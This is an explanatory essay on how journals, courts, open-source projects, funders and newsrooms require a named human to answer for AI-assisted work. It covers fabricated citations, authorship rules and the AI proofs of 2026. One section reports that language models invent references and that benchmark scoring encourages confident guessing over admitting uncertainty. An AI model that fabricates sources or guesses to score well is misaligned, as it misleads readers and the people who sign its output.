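# Where Institutions Require a Human to Answer for Work Done with AI: Journals, Courts, Software, Research Funding and News

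## What it means to be accountable for a task

Being accountable for work that an AI system has partly or wholly produced means having to explain it and bear the consequences if it is faulty. Since 2023, scientific journals, courts, open-source software projects, research funders and newsrooms have written rules on this. Many of these rules allow a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do the drafting, but the rules are much stricter about who signs the work.

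A language model can draft a legal brief, a medical paper or a patch (a proposed code change) for the Linux operating system. In a US federal court, a lawyer must still sign the brief, or a party without a lawyer must sign it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises authors, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, not to list an AI system as an author. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor vouches for a patch. A human name might not change the wording of any of these texts, but it ties each one to a person whom others can question and penalise.

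### An actor and a forum

In ordinary speech, "accountable" can mean "responsible", "transparent" or "good". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined accountability more narrowly, as something that holds between two parties. One of them, the actor, must give reasons for what it has done to the other, the forum, which can question the actor and judge its conduct, and that judgement can have consequences for the actor. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition applies with little change to a law firm or a laboratory.

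After the fact, the actor tells the forum what it did and, if something went wrong, gives its reasons. The forum can then ask further questions or dispute whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum reaches a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be an individual, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or a parliament. In the rules on AI, the actor is usually a named human, the accountable person.

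Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last step, the possibility of sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require that the forum be able to impose sanctions, whether or not it ever does, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. A chatbot can generate an explanation of a paragraph it drafted and keep answering follow-up questions, so it comes close to qualifying under the looser definition. It fails Bovens's definition because a judge cannot fine it and a bar association cannot take away its licence. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but the developer is a different actor, and rarely the one the editor or judge is dealing with.

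The consequences can be informal. Bovens counts bad publicity, and even having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Consequences can also come from outside the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and leaves parliament to act. Journals often work the same way, since an editor cannot discipline an author directly but can report the author to the university that employs them.

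Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands". Where many people contribute to a result, an outsider can rarely tell who did what, so the forum has to choose whether to hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member at all, or each person in proportion to their part. An AI system adds a contributor that the forum cannot hold to account. Courts mostly respond by holding to account the people who signed the filing or put the faulty passage in it. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers over case citations that ChatGPT had invented and removed them from the case, but released their law firm without sanction.

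### What accountability is not

Doing a task, checking it and answering for it usually fall to one person, but they can be divided among several. Judge Kearney (2026) ruled on such a case in January 2026, in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, after his chambers found at least eight false citations in a motion to dismiss a trademark claim in a federal court in Pennsylvania. A new law clerk at a New York firm had done the research with AI tools from the legal publisher LexisNexis. The firm's senior lawyer had asked the clerk to double-check the citations and had then signed the motion. A Pennsylvania lawyer, whose sponsorship the New York lawyer needed to appear in that court, had no part in the drafting but also signed, without reading the cases. Kearney held that both signers had violated Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who files a paper certifies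 having made a reasonable inquiry into its law and facts.

The Pennsylvania lawyer was therefore accountable without having done the task. This is not specific to AI, since a partner who signs an associate's brief has long been in the same position.

Being accountable for a harm also differs from causing it. The clerk, if anyone, produced the false citations, but never had to answer to the court. The firm dismissed the clerk, a decision Kearney called "a misallocation of responsibility". In Bovens's terms, the clerk was an actor before one forum, the employer, while the two signers were actors before another, the judge. Punishing the clerk therefore did not relieve the signers of their accountability to the judge.

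One person can delegate checking to another, like any other task. The senior lawyer argued in her defence that she had done so and had received the clerk's assurance. Kearney replied that the duty attaches at filing, however the firm delegates work internally. People also commonly check work they aren't accountable for, as when a friend proofreads a doctoral thesis. An accountable person may also be unable to realistically check what an AI system produces. This problem is close to what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly answer for a harm.

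Legal liability, a duty in law to pay or to suffer a penalty, overlaps with accountability but is not the same thing. The senior lawyer in Pennsylvania was both accountable and liable, and paid $4,000. A scientist whose paper contains invented references may owe nobody damages but still have to explain them to an editor who can retract the paper. Conversely, an employer whose driver hits a parked van will usually owe the cost of the repair, and the van's owner need not ask the employer to justify anything.

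Disclosure is what people most often confuse with accountability. Bovens points out that transparency in government gives a forum information it needs but does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise that information. A blogger who adds "written with AI" under a post has disclosed the use of AI, but readers still cannot make the blogger defend a false claim in the post. Conversely, a lawyer who cites a case that does not exist has to answer for it, whether a chatbot or the lawyer invented the case.

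### Three kinds of rule

A *disclosure rule* allows the use of AI if the user declares it. A *responsibility rule* allows the use if a named person checks the result and answers for it. A *human-only rule* requires a person to do the task and forbids the use of AI even if it is declared and the result is checked.

Suppose a researcher has a language model draft a text, confirms that every line is correct, and tells no one that a model wrote it. The researcher has satisfied a responsibility rule but broken a disclosure rule, which a one-line declaration would have satisfied. The researcher would have broken a human-only rule even with the declaration.

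Policies mix the three kinds of rule, sometimes within a few lines. One page of the ICMJE guidance contains both a disclosure rule, under which users say which tool they used and for what purpose, and a responsibility rule, under which humans are "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of anything AI helped to generate. The Linux kernel documentation applies a responsibility rule to the code, all of which the human submitter must review and take full responsibility for. It applies a human-only rule to the sign-off.

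Some rules change in kind once AI use passes a *threshold*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, set one for grant applications. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the agency does not regard an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI has "substantially developed" it or any section of it. Applicants may use AI below that threshold. Above it, careful checking does not help, because the agency objects to where the ideas came from. The notice's wording leaves room to argue about where the threshold lies, and many disputes about AI rules are over words like "substantially".

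Under Bovens's definition of accountability, disclosure gives the forum something to ask about, and a responsibility rule settles in advance who must explain the work. A human-only rule instead directs how people work before there is any result to judge. Bovens classes such rules as control, a broader category that includes accountability. The need for someone to answer for the work is not enough to justify a human-only rule, because a responsibility rule already meets that need and is less burdensome.

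### Five forums

The forum for a journal article is the editor, who can refuse the manuscript or retract the paper after publication. The forum for a court filing is the judge, who can impose a fine, strike the document, remove the lawyer from the case or refer the lawyer to the bar authorities, according to Kearney. In open-source software, the forum is the maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code. Their main power is to refuse or ignore a contribution; the kernel documentation warns that they may disregard a bug report without a working demonstration of the bug. A research funder can reject the application or act after the award. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, a University of California, San Francisco page for its researchers, mentions misconduct reviews and the possible termination of grants.

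Newsrooms fit the definition least well. An editor or publisher has editorial responsibility, the duty to answer for whatever the outlet publishes, no matter who or what drafted it. The forum is mainly the readers, who can withdraw their trust and cancel their subscriptions. Bovens was unsure about similar cases, in which public agencies answer to citizens at large, because a loosely defined public often has no means of passing judgement or imposing a sanction. He left open, as an empirical question, whether such arrangements amount to full accountability.

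### Why language models invent references

*Fabricated citations*, references to cases, papers or quotations that do not exist, have done more than any other failure to bring these rules into use. Understanding how they arise helps in judging the rules, because people are not used to catching this kind of mistake.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a large body of text. The model does not look up references unless it is connected to a search tool. It continues the text in a likely way, and references are easy to continue because they follow a rigid template of names, title, journal and year. *GhostCite* (2026) describes how, for machine-learning papers, the model combines likely names ("Vaswani"), likely venues ("NeurIPS", a leading conference) and the field's vocabulary into a citation that looks right but refers to no real paper.

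*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model gets the form right and the facts wrong. Any model that generates text can also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors. A model learns to sort correct spellings from incorrect ones well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. In a simplified setting, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong after the first stage of training is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of them wrong, even when the data contain no mistakes. The authorship of an obscure paper is much more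 like a birthday than like spelling.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews a test of GPT-4o that fits this explanation. The model fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28 to 29% on less widely known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

Later training reduces these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers measure progress encourages models to keep guessing. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses will therefore outscore one that answers "I don't know" when unsure, and developers tend to pick the model with the higher score.

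Models vary widely in how often they fabricate references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each model passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed and asked for the missing item, without web search. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% cited a title that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it fabricated about one reference in five.

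Errors in references to real papers may be more troublesome for anyone who has to sign. When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97.1% of the time but the author list only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. Someone who clicks the link and sees a real paper with the expected first author could easily stop checking there. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that false references persist even in systems with web search.

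Fabricated citations are a strong reason for responsibility rules, since a person who opens and reads each source will catch nearly all of them. They explain human-only rules much less well. The NIH's objection to an application that AI has substantially developed would apply even if every reference were real, and the kernel's ban on AI sign-offs has nothing to do with whether the code works. Which tasks do institutions let people delegate if they disclose it, which do they allow only when a person answers for the result, and which do they reserve for people? Why do they draw the lines there?

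## Authorship: why journals will not name an AI as an author

Researchers may delegate much of a scientific paper to AI, from the code to the prose, but the bodies whose rules most journals follow hold them responsible for the text and do not let them name the AI system as an author. The reasons for excluding AI from authorship are convincing for an ordinary paper written with a chatbot's help. They are harder to defend when an AI system has done nearly all the thinking, as with several mathematical proofs in 2026.

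### What an author has to do

Many medical journals take their definition of an author from ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, which requires an author to meet four conditions. The author must have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data. They must also have drafted the work or reviewed it critically, have approved the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of it. People who meet only some of these conditions, such as a technical editor or someone who raised the funding, go in the acknowledgements.

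A language model can arguably meet the conditions on contribution and drafting, since models already analyse data and write text every day. It is less clear that a model can give approval. It can output the words "I approve", but nobody would take them as a commitment. ICMJE excludes chatbots solely because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The committee kept that reasoning when it gave AI its own section in January 2026, a change that ICMJE (2026) announced. Within that section, *Use of AI by Authors* also warns that hiding AI use may count as misconduct.

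In February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, likewise held that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper (COPE, 2023). It added that a tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare whether it has conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The American Mathematical Society adopted this statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

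The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of computer science's journals and conference papers, has the most explicit rule. ACM (2023) requires every author to be "an identifiable human being" who made substantial intellectual contributions and takes full responsibility for all the content. According to ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, no generative AI tool can be an author "under any conditions". ACM has since stopped requiring authors to declare that AI helped with the writing, according to an updated policy quoted in *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* from SIGCSE TS, an ACM conference on computing education. ACM still required human authors in August 2026, when the mathematician Michael Harris quoted the rule in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

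In short, the argument is that an author must be able to answer for the work, an AI system cannot answer for anything, and so an AI system cannot be an author. The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises need some revision.

### How much one author answers for

ICMJE says that being accountable for all aspects of a paper means ensuring that questions about any part of it are "appropriately investigated and resolved". Many human authors could not defend every part themselves. A surgeon on a clinical trial may be unable to defend the statistics, and the statistician may know nothing about the surgery. Each author should know which colleague is responsible for which part and have confidence in that colleague's integrity. An author who cannot explain a figure can still answer for it by finding the person who can and making sure the question is resolved.

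ACM asks for more, requiring every author to accept full responsibility, but it adds that "not all authors will necessarily be held equally accountable". It also lets authors who die before publication stay on the byline if their estate or next of kin agrees, even though they can no longer reply to an editor.

Particle physicists have broadened authorship the most. Harris, drawing on the historian Peter Galison, gives examples in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*. In 1988 the collaboration behind a new detector at Stanford decided that all its physicists would be authors of its physics papers. Under a 1994 rule at Fermilab's DØ detector in the United States, authors had to work twelve hours a week on a mixed list of tasks. The people who wrote these rules can hardly have expected each physicist to defend every paper line by line.

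The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, in which each author must be someone the forum can call on and the authors together must answer for the whole work. A reader commenting under Harris's post asked why, if the human authors answer for all the content anyway, including AI's part, the AI could not be listed as a co-author with no responsibility of its own. Such a byline would be more accurate about who did what. But editors and readers also use the byline as a list of people to ask, and a name that nobody can ask makes the list less useful. ICMJE also excludes humans who contributed but have not agreed to be accountable, so it is not singling out AI.

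### Why an AI system cannot answer

The claim that an AI "cannot be responsible" might be legal, moral or practical. COPE makes the legal claim when it calls AI tools non-legal entities. That claim is the least durable of the three, because legislatures decide what counts as a legal entity. Companies already count, so a developer could sign the copyright form for its model.

Pennock (2026) makes the moral version of the argument in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, saying that systems able to do research independently do not qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Harris makes a related point about intention. If a pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof by chance, the pile would not be the proof's author. And after gas leaked from a Union Carbide tank at Bhopal, courts argued for decades over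 who was responsible, but nobody proposed blaming the tank. These comparisons will not persuade anyone who thinks AI systems are unlike tanks and blocks. A system that works towards a proof through many steps, dropping approaches that fail, is at least a better candidate for having aims than a tank. Journals would be unwise to wait for philosophers to settle this before deciding who can be named as an author.

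The best reason to accept that an AI cannot be held accountable for a paper is that a journal has no effective way to penalise it. This holds whatever one thinks about machine intentions. *ACM Publications Policy* (Mandryk, 2023) describes the penalties for an author who commits a serious violation, which include a one-year publication ban and a letter to the author's dean, chair or supervisor. A language model has no dean, chair or supervisor to receive the letter. A ban would apply only to a product name, and the developer could submit papers under the next version's name a few months later.

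### What answering costs a human author

Human authors can face consequences for their papers, and in May 2026 arXiv made those consequences more severe. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science use the repository to post papers before or without peer review. Its policy already made authors fully responsible for their papers "irrespective of how the contents are generated", The Next Web reported. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, then announced a one-year ban for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked what a language model produced.

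Dietterich's examples of such evidence include references to papers that do not exist, a chatbot's leftover offer to make further changes, and a table of invented data with a note to fill in the real numbers. A moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal. After the one-year ban, an author can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted.

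The ban is more about what an error shows about the author than about the error itself. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) quotes Dietterich as saying that evidence of this kind "means we can't trust anything in the paper". An invented reference does little harm in itself and is easy to delete, but it shows that nobody opened the source, so a reader cannot know what else went unread. The ban does not prohibit AI use, and an author who has a model draft the whole paper and then checks it properly does not break it.

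Fabricated references are still rare in published work but have become much more common. The Next Web describes an audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who examined 2.5 million biomedical papers and 126 million references. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. Some of the affected papers had passed peer review. Times Higher Education cites a study by Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg and others that found nearly 150,000 fabricated references in preprints posted to four repositories in 2025.

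Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomed the aim of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Staff must judge every case and handle the appeals, and Zhao's group expects thousands of affected manuscripts a year. Richardson argued that if arXiv punishes only a few of them, the risk will be too small to change behaviour. ArXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. If fabricated references were only as common there as in the biomedical papers of early 2026, moderators would face, by a rough calculation, more than a hundred cases a month.

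That is a heavy load for a largely volunteer system, but these cases are simpler than most misconduct inquiries because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. A severe penalty can also deter people even if arXiv applies it unevenly. In machine learning, where most people read papers on arXiv first, losing access for a year and then facing a lasting restriction could seriously harm a junior researcher. Richardson's objection is stronger for AI-written falsehoods that can't be found by searching for a title.

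Under COPE guidelines, journals should retract an article if they cannot verify its authorship or if there are "serious concerns about accountability for the research", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

### A company as author

If a model cannot answer for a paper but its developer can, the developer might be listed as the author instead. OpenAI did this in May 2026, after one of its unreleased models disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The technical paper listed "OpenAI" as its only author.

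The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the byline in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity. An earlier post there had named the OpenAI researchers who prompted a model and checked its proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that the people "at the end of the funnel" should not get all the credit. Fortnow agreed and compared the case with a CERN paper on the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" as its author line and lists nearly three thousand authors at the end. He concluded that if OpenAI wanted to publish formally, it should also list everyone who had worked on the model and appoint a corresponding author to handle the matters COPE raises.

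The list at the end of the ATLAS paper matters because ICMJE accepts a group name on the byline only if the corresponding author identifies the members who can take credit and responsibility, each of whom should meet all four conditions. ACM does not accept collective authorship at all. A company name alone would fail under both policies. A company does meet COPE's legal tests, since it can hold copyright and declare its interests, and it can lose money and reputation, but it cannot understand the paper. An editor who writes to the company will get a reply from whoever has the job that year and will have no way to see who did what, which is Bovens's problem of many hands again.

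Fortnow also distinguishes between models that a developer keeps in-house and models it has released. If an outsider uses a released model to settle an open question, even with a single prompt, Fortnow considers the model a tool and the outsider the only author. This makes sense as a rule about who answers for the work, because the outsider chose to publish it. But it assigns credit oddly, since the same model could produce the same proof from the same prompt, and the author would be a company of thousands if the model were in-house but one person if it had been released.

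### Proofs that a computer has checked

The other premise is that a paper needs someone to answer for it, but in mathematics a human may have less to vouch for if the proof has been checked by Lean, a proof assistant. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) has a section headed "Affirm the humanity of authorship", which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Human authors alone must answer for the correctness of the arguments and the completeness of the citations. The declaration grew out of a workshop at Leiden University in September 2025 and appeared in June 2026, a few weeks after the Erdős result. By then, journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could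 vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 3,300 people had signed it by the end of July.

Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal who attended the workshop, did not sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagines an AI system that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there, and formalises its solutions so that no serious doubt remains about their correctness. Then, he writes, "there would be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, declined to sign on the same grounds, according to Harris, who helped write the declaration. Harris takes both men to want authorship opened to AI, but Gowers does not go that far in his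 post. He says that nobody has credited a human with the solution to the Erdős problem and that nobody should. He would apparently accept a theorem with no author.

His thought experiment leaves out something Lean cannot check. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, but somebody still has to answer for whether that theorem is the one announced, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions. In October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain computations must be. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Anthropic's paper states that AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed version.

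Comparing the statements is far easier than checking a proof, because a statement and its definitions may fill only a page or two, while the proof may run to millions of lines. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it the next day (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Unlike most AI output, a formally checked proof leaves a person to answer only for something a person can check.

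Lean also cannot show whether a model took an idea from a paper it did not cite, and it does not explain anything. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and that no human has read it through. It quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that the Lean file is not a proof because a proof has to be something people can share, understand and learn from. That seems too strong, because the theorem is proved and other mathematicians can now rely on it. But an author is normally expected to be able to say why a result holds, and nobody can yet do that for this one. Gowers expects language models to become good at explaining such proofs. If they do, readers will need the author less for explanations too.

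### The names on the AI proofs of 2026

Anthropic handled authorship differently for two results within a few months. In August 2026 a research version of Claude, the company's language model, proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros obey the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Anthropic called the write-up "Claude's paper" and said that two of its mathematicians had studied and validated it. The proof of the full hypothesis was released on 20 November under Alpöge's name. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". The Lean organisations congratulated him personally, although by his own account "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

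Three days later Anthropic posted a 70-page proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that the byline reads "CLAUDE · ANTHROPIC", with no human name. This lists Claude as a scientist would be listed, by name and then employer. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's researchers had helped to improve the presentation.

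These bylines may well be a fair record of who did what. Alpöge worked on the mathematics. The staff on the VP ≠ VNP paper seem to have done the kind of work that ICMJE classes as writing assistance and says belongs in the acknowledgements. But an editor with a question about that paper could not tell from the byline whom to ask. Anthropic published it in its own online repository, where no editor applies a journal's rules. To publish it in an ACM journal, the company would need a human author.

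### Credit and responsibility apart

It might not be easy to find a human author for work generated by an AI. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results that an internal model had reached on long-open problems, using about $2,000 worth of computing at the company's prices. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions, and that "we take responsibility for their correctness". The model generated the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI argues that claiming human authorship for them would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work.

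Harris replied that ACM's rules would force the company to name human authors if it wanted to publish in ACM's journals. They would, but they also require each author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. The model made that contribution but cannot answer for it, and the staff who can answer for the work may not have contributed enough. Choosing the problems could arguably count as conception. If it doesn't, a paper of this kind has no eligible author, and naming a staff member anyway comes close to what ACM calls gift authorship, which means listing someone who did not contribute significantly.

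One of the declaration's authors, whom Harris quotes anonymously, called it "extremely political" for OpenAI to take "all responsibility and no credit". A reader of Harris's blog argued that whoever takes the credit for a paper's good points should take the blame for its bad ones. This makes sense because a person who stands to gain from a result is tempted to publish too soon, and the prospect of blame discourages that. Someone who can only be blamed has little reason to sign. OpenAI is an unusual signatory, though, because it gives up authorship but still benefits, since every report that its model solved a famous problem advertises the company.

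Elsewhere, people separate credit from responsibility. Acknowledgements in medical papers credit people who do not answer for the paper. Someone who did little of the writing can also be responsible for it. At the end of *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a future co-chair of an ACM conference reveals that AI wrote most of the blog post from a detailed prompt, in about an hour of the blogger's time. The blogger takes full responsibility for the content and says it entirely reflects their opinion. A reader who finds a mistake in the post knows whom to write to without knowing who chose the words.

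The separation causes more trouble for people who judge careers by bylines. Hiring committees and prize juries treat a name on a paper as a record of achievement, and the Leiden Declaration defends human authorship partly because mathematicians' standards of merit depend on it. Humans may get less credit in any case. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman points out that mathematicians cite the results they use directly but rarely the results behind those, so human work will disappear from citations as more AI proofs build on it.

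The people responsible for a result may therefore not deserve the credit for it, and journals need a human name only for responsibility. Accountability justifies keeping AI off the byline, but it does not show that the humans listed there made the discovery. A journal that wants to be accurate about who did has to say so elsewhere in the paper. Gowers thinks that if one person gets a language model to solve an important problem at the first attempt, and another takes the trouble to digest the solution and explain it to other mathematicians, the second person should get most of the credit.

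## How much AI may contribute before the work stops being a person's own

A journal that refuses to list AI as an author still has to decide how much of the paper AI may write. Almost everyone would let AI correct an author's punctuation but not invent data. The rules differ on the tasks in between, such as drafting, analysis, finding references, coming up with ideas and forming opinions.

For these tasks, the test is whether the person or the AI makes the choices that the forum is judging. If the AI makes them, it is substituting for the person rather than helping, even if the person approves them afterwards. The same task can therefore be help in one document and substitution in another, even if the model writes the same number of words in both. When a model drafts the methods section of a drug trial from the investigators' notes, it is helping, because readers are judging the trial, which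 the investigators designed. When a model writes a letter disputing the trial's conclusions and a cardiologist signs it, readers are judging reasoning that the cardiologist may not have done.

### Nine uses of AI in a manuscript

The most systematic list of uses is in *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from STM, an international association of scientific publishers. The list runs from correcting an author's language to passing off AI output as original research results. The uses in between are drafting and translating text, making illustrations, tidying the presentation of data, drawing graphs from data, making code more readable and suggesting references.

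STM takes a position only on the first and last uses on the list. Under its 2023 guidelines, authors need not declare language correction, and publishers should prohibit authors from presenting AI output as real data. Each publisher decides whether to allow the other seven uses and whether authors must declare them to editors only or to readers as well.

Under STM's definitions, running a grammar checker over text that a person wrote is correction, but having AI significantly expand or rewrite the text is drafting. Asking AI for articles related to the research while preparing a manuscript is reference-gathering. The classification covers only manuscript preparation, so it leaves out using AI to find reading during the research or to come up with the idea for a study.

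Journals differ on whether AI may generate content. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that, of 97 journals with AI rules, 77 allowed it and 16 prohibited it. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found that, of 84 journals, 22 allowed it and 38 prohibited it. Nearly all the journals in both groups required disclosure. Most also allowed AI for "manuscript writing", which is hard to tell apart from generating content, so some of the difference may come from how the researchers sorted the policies. Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens* reports that a wider consultation on how to report AI use has followed STM's classification.

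### The JAMA Network's rules, task by task

The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and twelve other medical journals, barred AI authors and began requiring disclosure in 2023, and in 2024 it specified what authors must disclose, according to Editage's *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026). In August 2026 it revised its rules to forbid some uses even when authors disclose them. The fullest account of the new rules is RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), whose author declares having used AI to research and organise it.

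| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| Checking grammar and spelling with basic tools | No declaration needed |
| Drafting, rewriting or translating a research paper | Declare in the acknowledgements |
| Searching the literature | Declare in the acknowledgements |
| Using AI as a research method, for example to analyse data | Describe in the methods section |
| Drawing graphs from real results | Name the software and version in the figure legend |
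| Generating or formatting references | Forbidden |
| Drafting opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments | Forbidden |
| Drafting replies to reviewers or editors | Forbidden |
| Creating or altering clinical images, illustrations, video or audio | Forbidden unless it is part of the research method and fully disclosed |

A declaration in the acknowledgements must give the tool's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where the authors used it. The authors must also confirm that they take full responsibility for the result. Manusights' *JAMA's AI Policy* points out that only saying AI tools assisted with the manuscript would fail, because it leaves out nearly everything on the list. Editors may reject a paper whose declaration is missing or incomplete, or take corrective action after publication.

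The exemption for language correction is narrow. By Manusights' reading, an author must declare using ChatGPT to rephrase two sentences, but not accepting similar suggestions from a basic grammar checker. The rule depends on the tool as much as on the change. This makes some sense because a chatbot asked to improve a sentence can easily alter its meaning, and an editor cannot see how much it changed. But many word processors now contain language models, and an author may not know which kind of tool made a suggestion.

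The reasons for the bans differ. Journal Metrics, an unsigned blog on journal policies, argues that in each case the harm has already happened by the time an author declares anything. This is clearly right for clinical images, because a doctor reads a pathology slide as a record of a patient's tissue and would learn from an "AI-generated" label only that the record is worthless.

The argument for a ban is weaker for references, because a person can check them and authors answer for their accuracy anyway. A ban is still defensible because Topaz and colleagues found that models citing a real paper often invent its co-authors, and a quick look will miss that. Authors also lose very little, since reference-manager software copies the details from a database, and RheumNow reports that the editors recommend it instead. Authors may still use AI to search the literature if they declare it, but they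 must confirm that any paper it finds exists and enter the reference by other means. Reports disagree on whether AI may format references that an author has already verified. Journal Metrics interprets the rule as generally allowing it, while RheumNow, Editage and Manusights include formatting in the ban.

The editors ban the use of AI to draft opinion pieces, even accurate ones, because they want these formats to contain human insight. They had also seen a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from authors without expertise in the topic, which they presumed AI had helped to write.

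Translation is a hard case. The rules allow it with a declaration, so a Japanese cardiologist can presumably write a letter in Japanese and have a model translate it, although the model will choose every English word. A colleague who writes rough notes in English and has a model turn them into the same letter has probably broken the rule. The Japanese cardiologist worked out the argument in full sentences before using the model, and the ban seems designed to make sure writers do that themselves.

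### How many authors declare it

The editors tightened the rules partly because authors were declaring so little AI use. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) describes two research letters in *JAMA* that had measured the rate. Roy Perlis, a *JAMA* editor, and colleagues examined more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network's journals between August 2023 and October 2025. Only 3.3% declared any AI use, though the share rose from 1.71% to 5.97% over that period. Sara Schroter of the BMJ Group and colleagues found a rate of 5.7% among more than 25,000 submissions to BMJ journals in 2024. In both studies, most authors who declared AI use had used it to improve their language. Drafting made up 5.5% of the declared uses at JAMA.

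Disclosure rates in published papers are similar. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found AI-use disclosures in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5%), and *Lexical Diffusion* found them in 28 of 633 articles in the journal *Ophthalmology Science* (4.4%).

Estimates of actual use are far higher. Editage cites a preprint by Holzwarth and colleagues, who estimated that 89 to 90% of the biomedical papers in the PubMed Central archive showed signs of AI-assisted writing by the end of 2025. Even the highest rate in the JAMA study is about a fifteenth of that. Another comparison, by Sweeney and colleagues, put use at 90% and disclosure at 1%.

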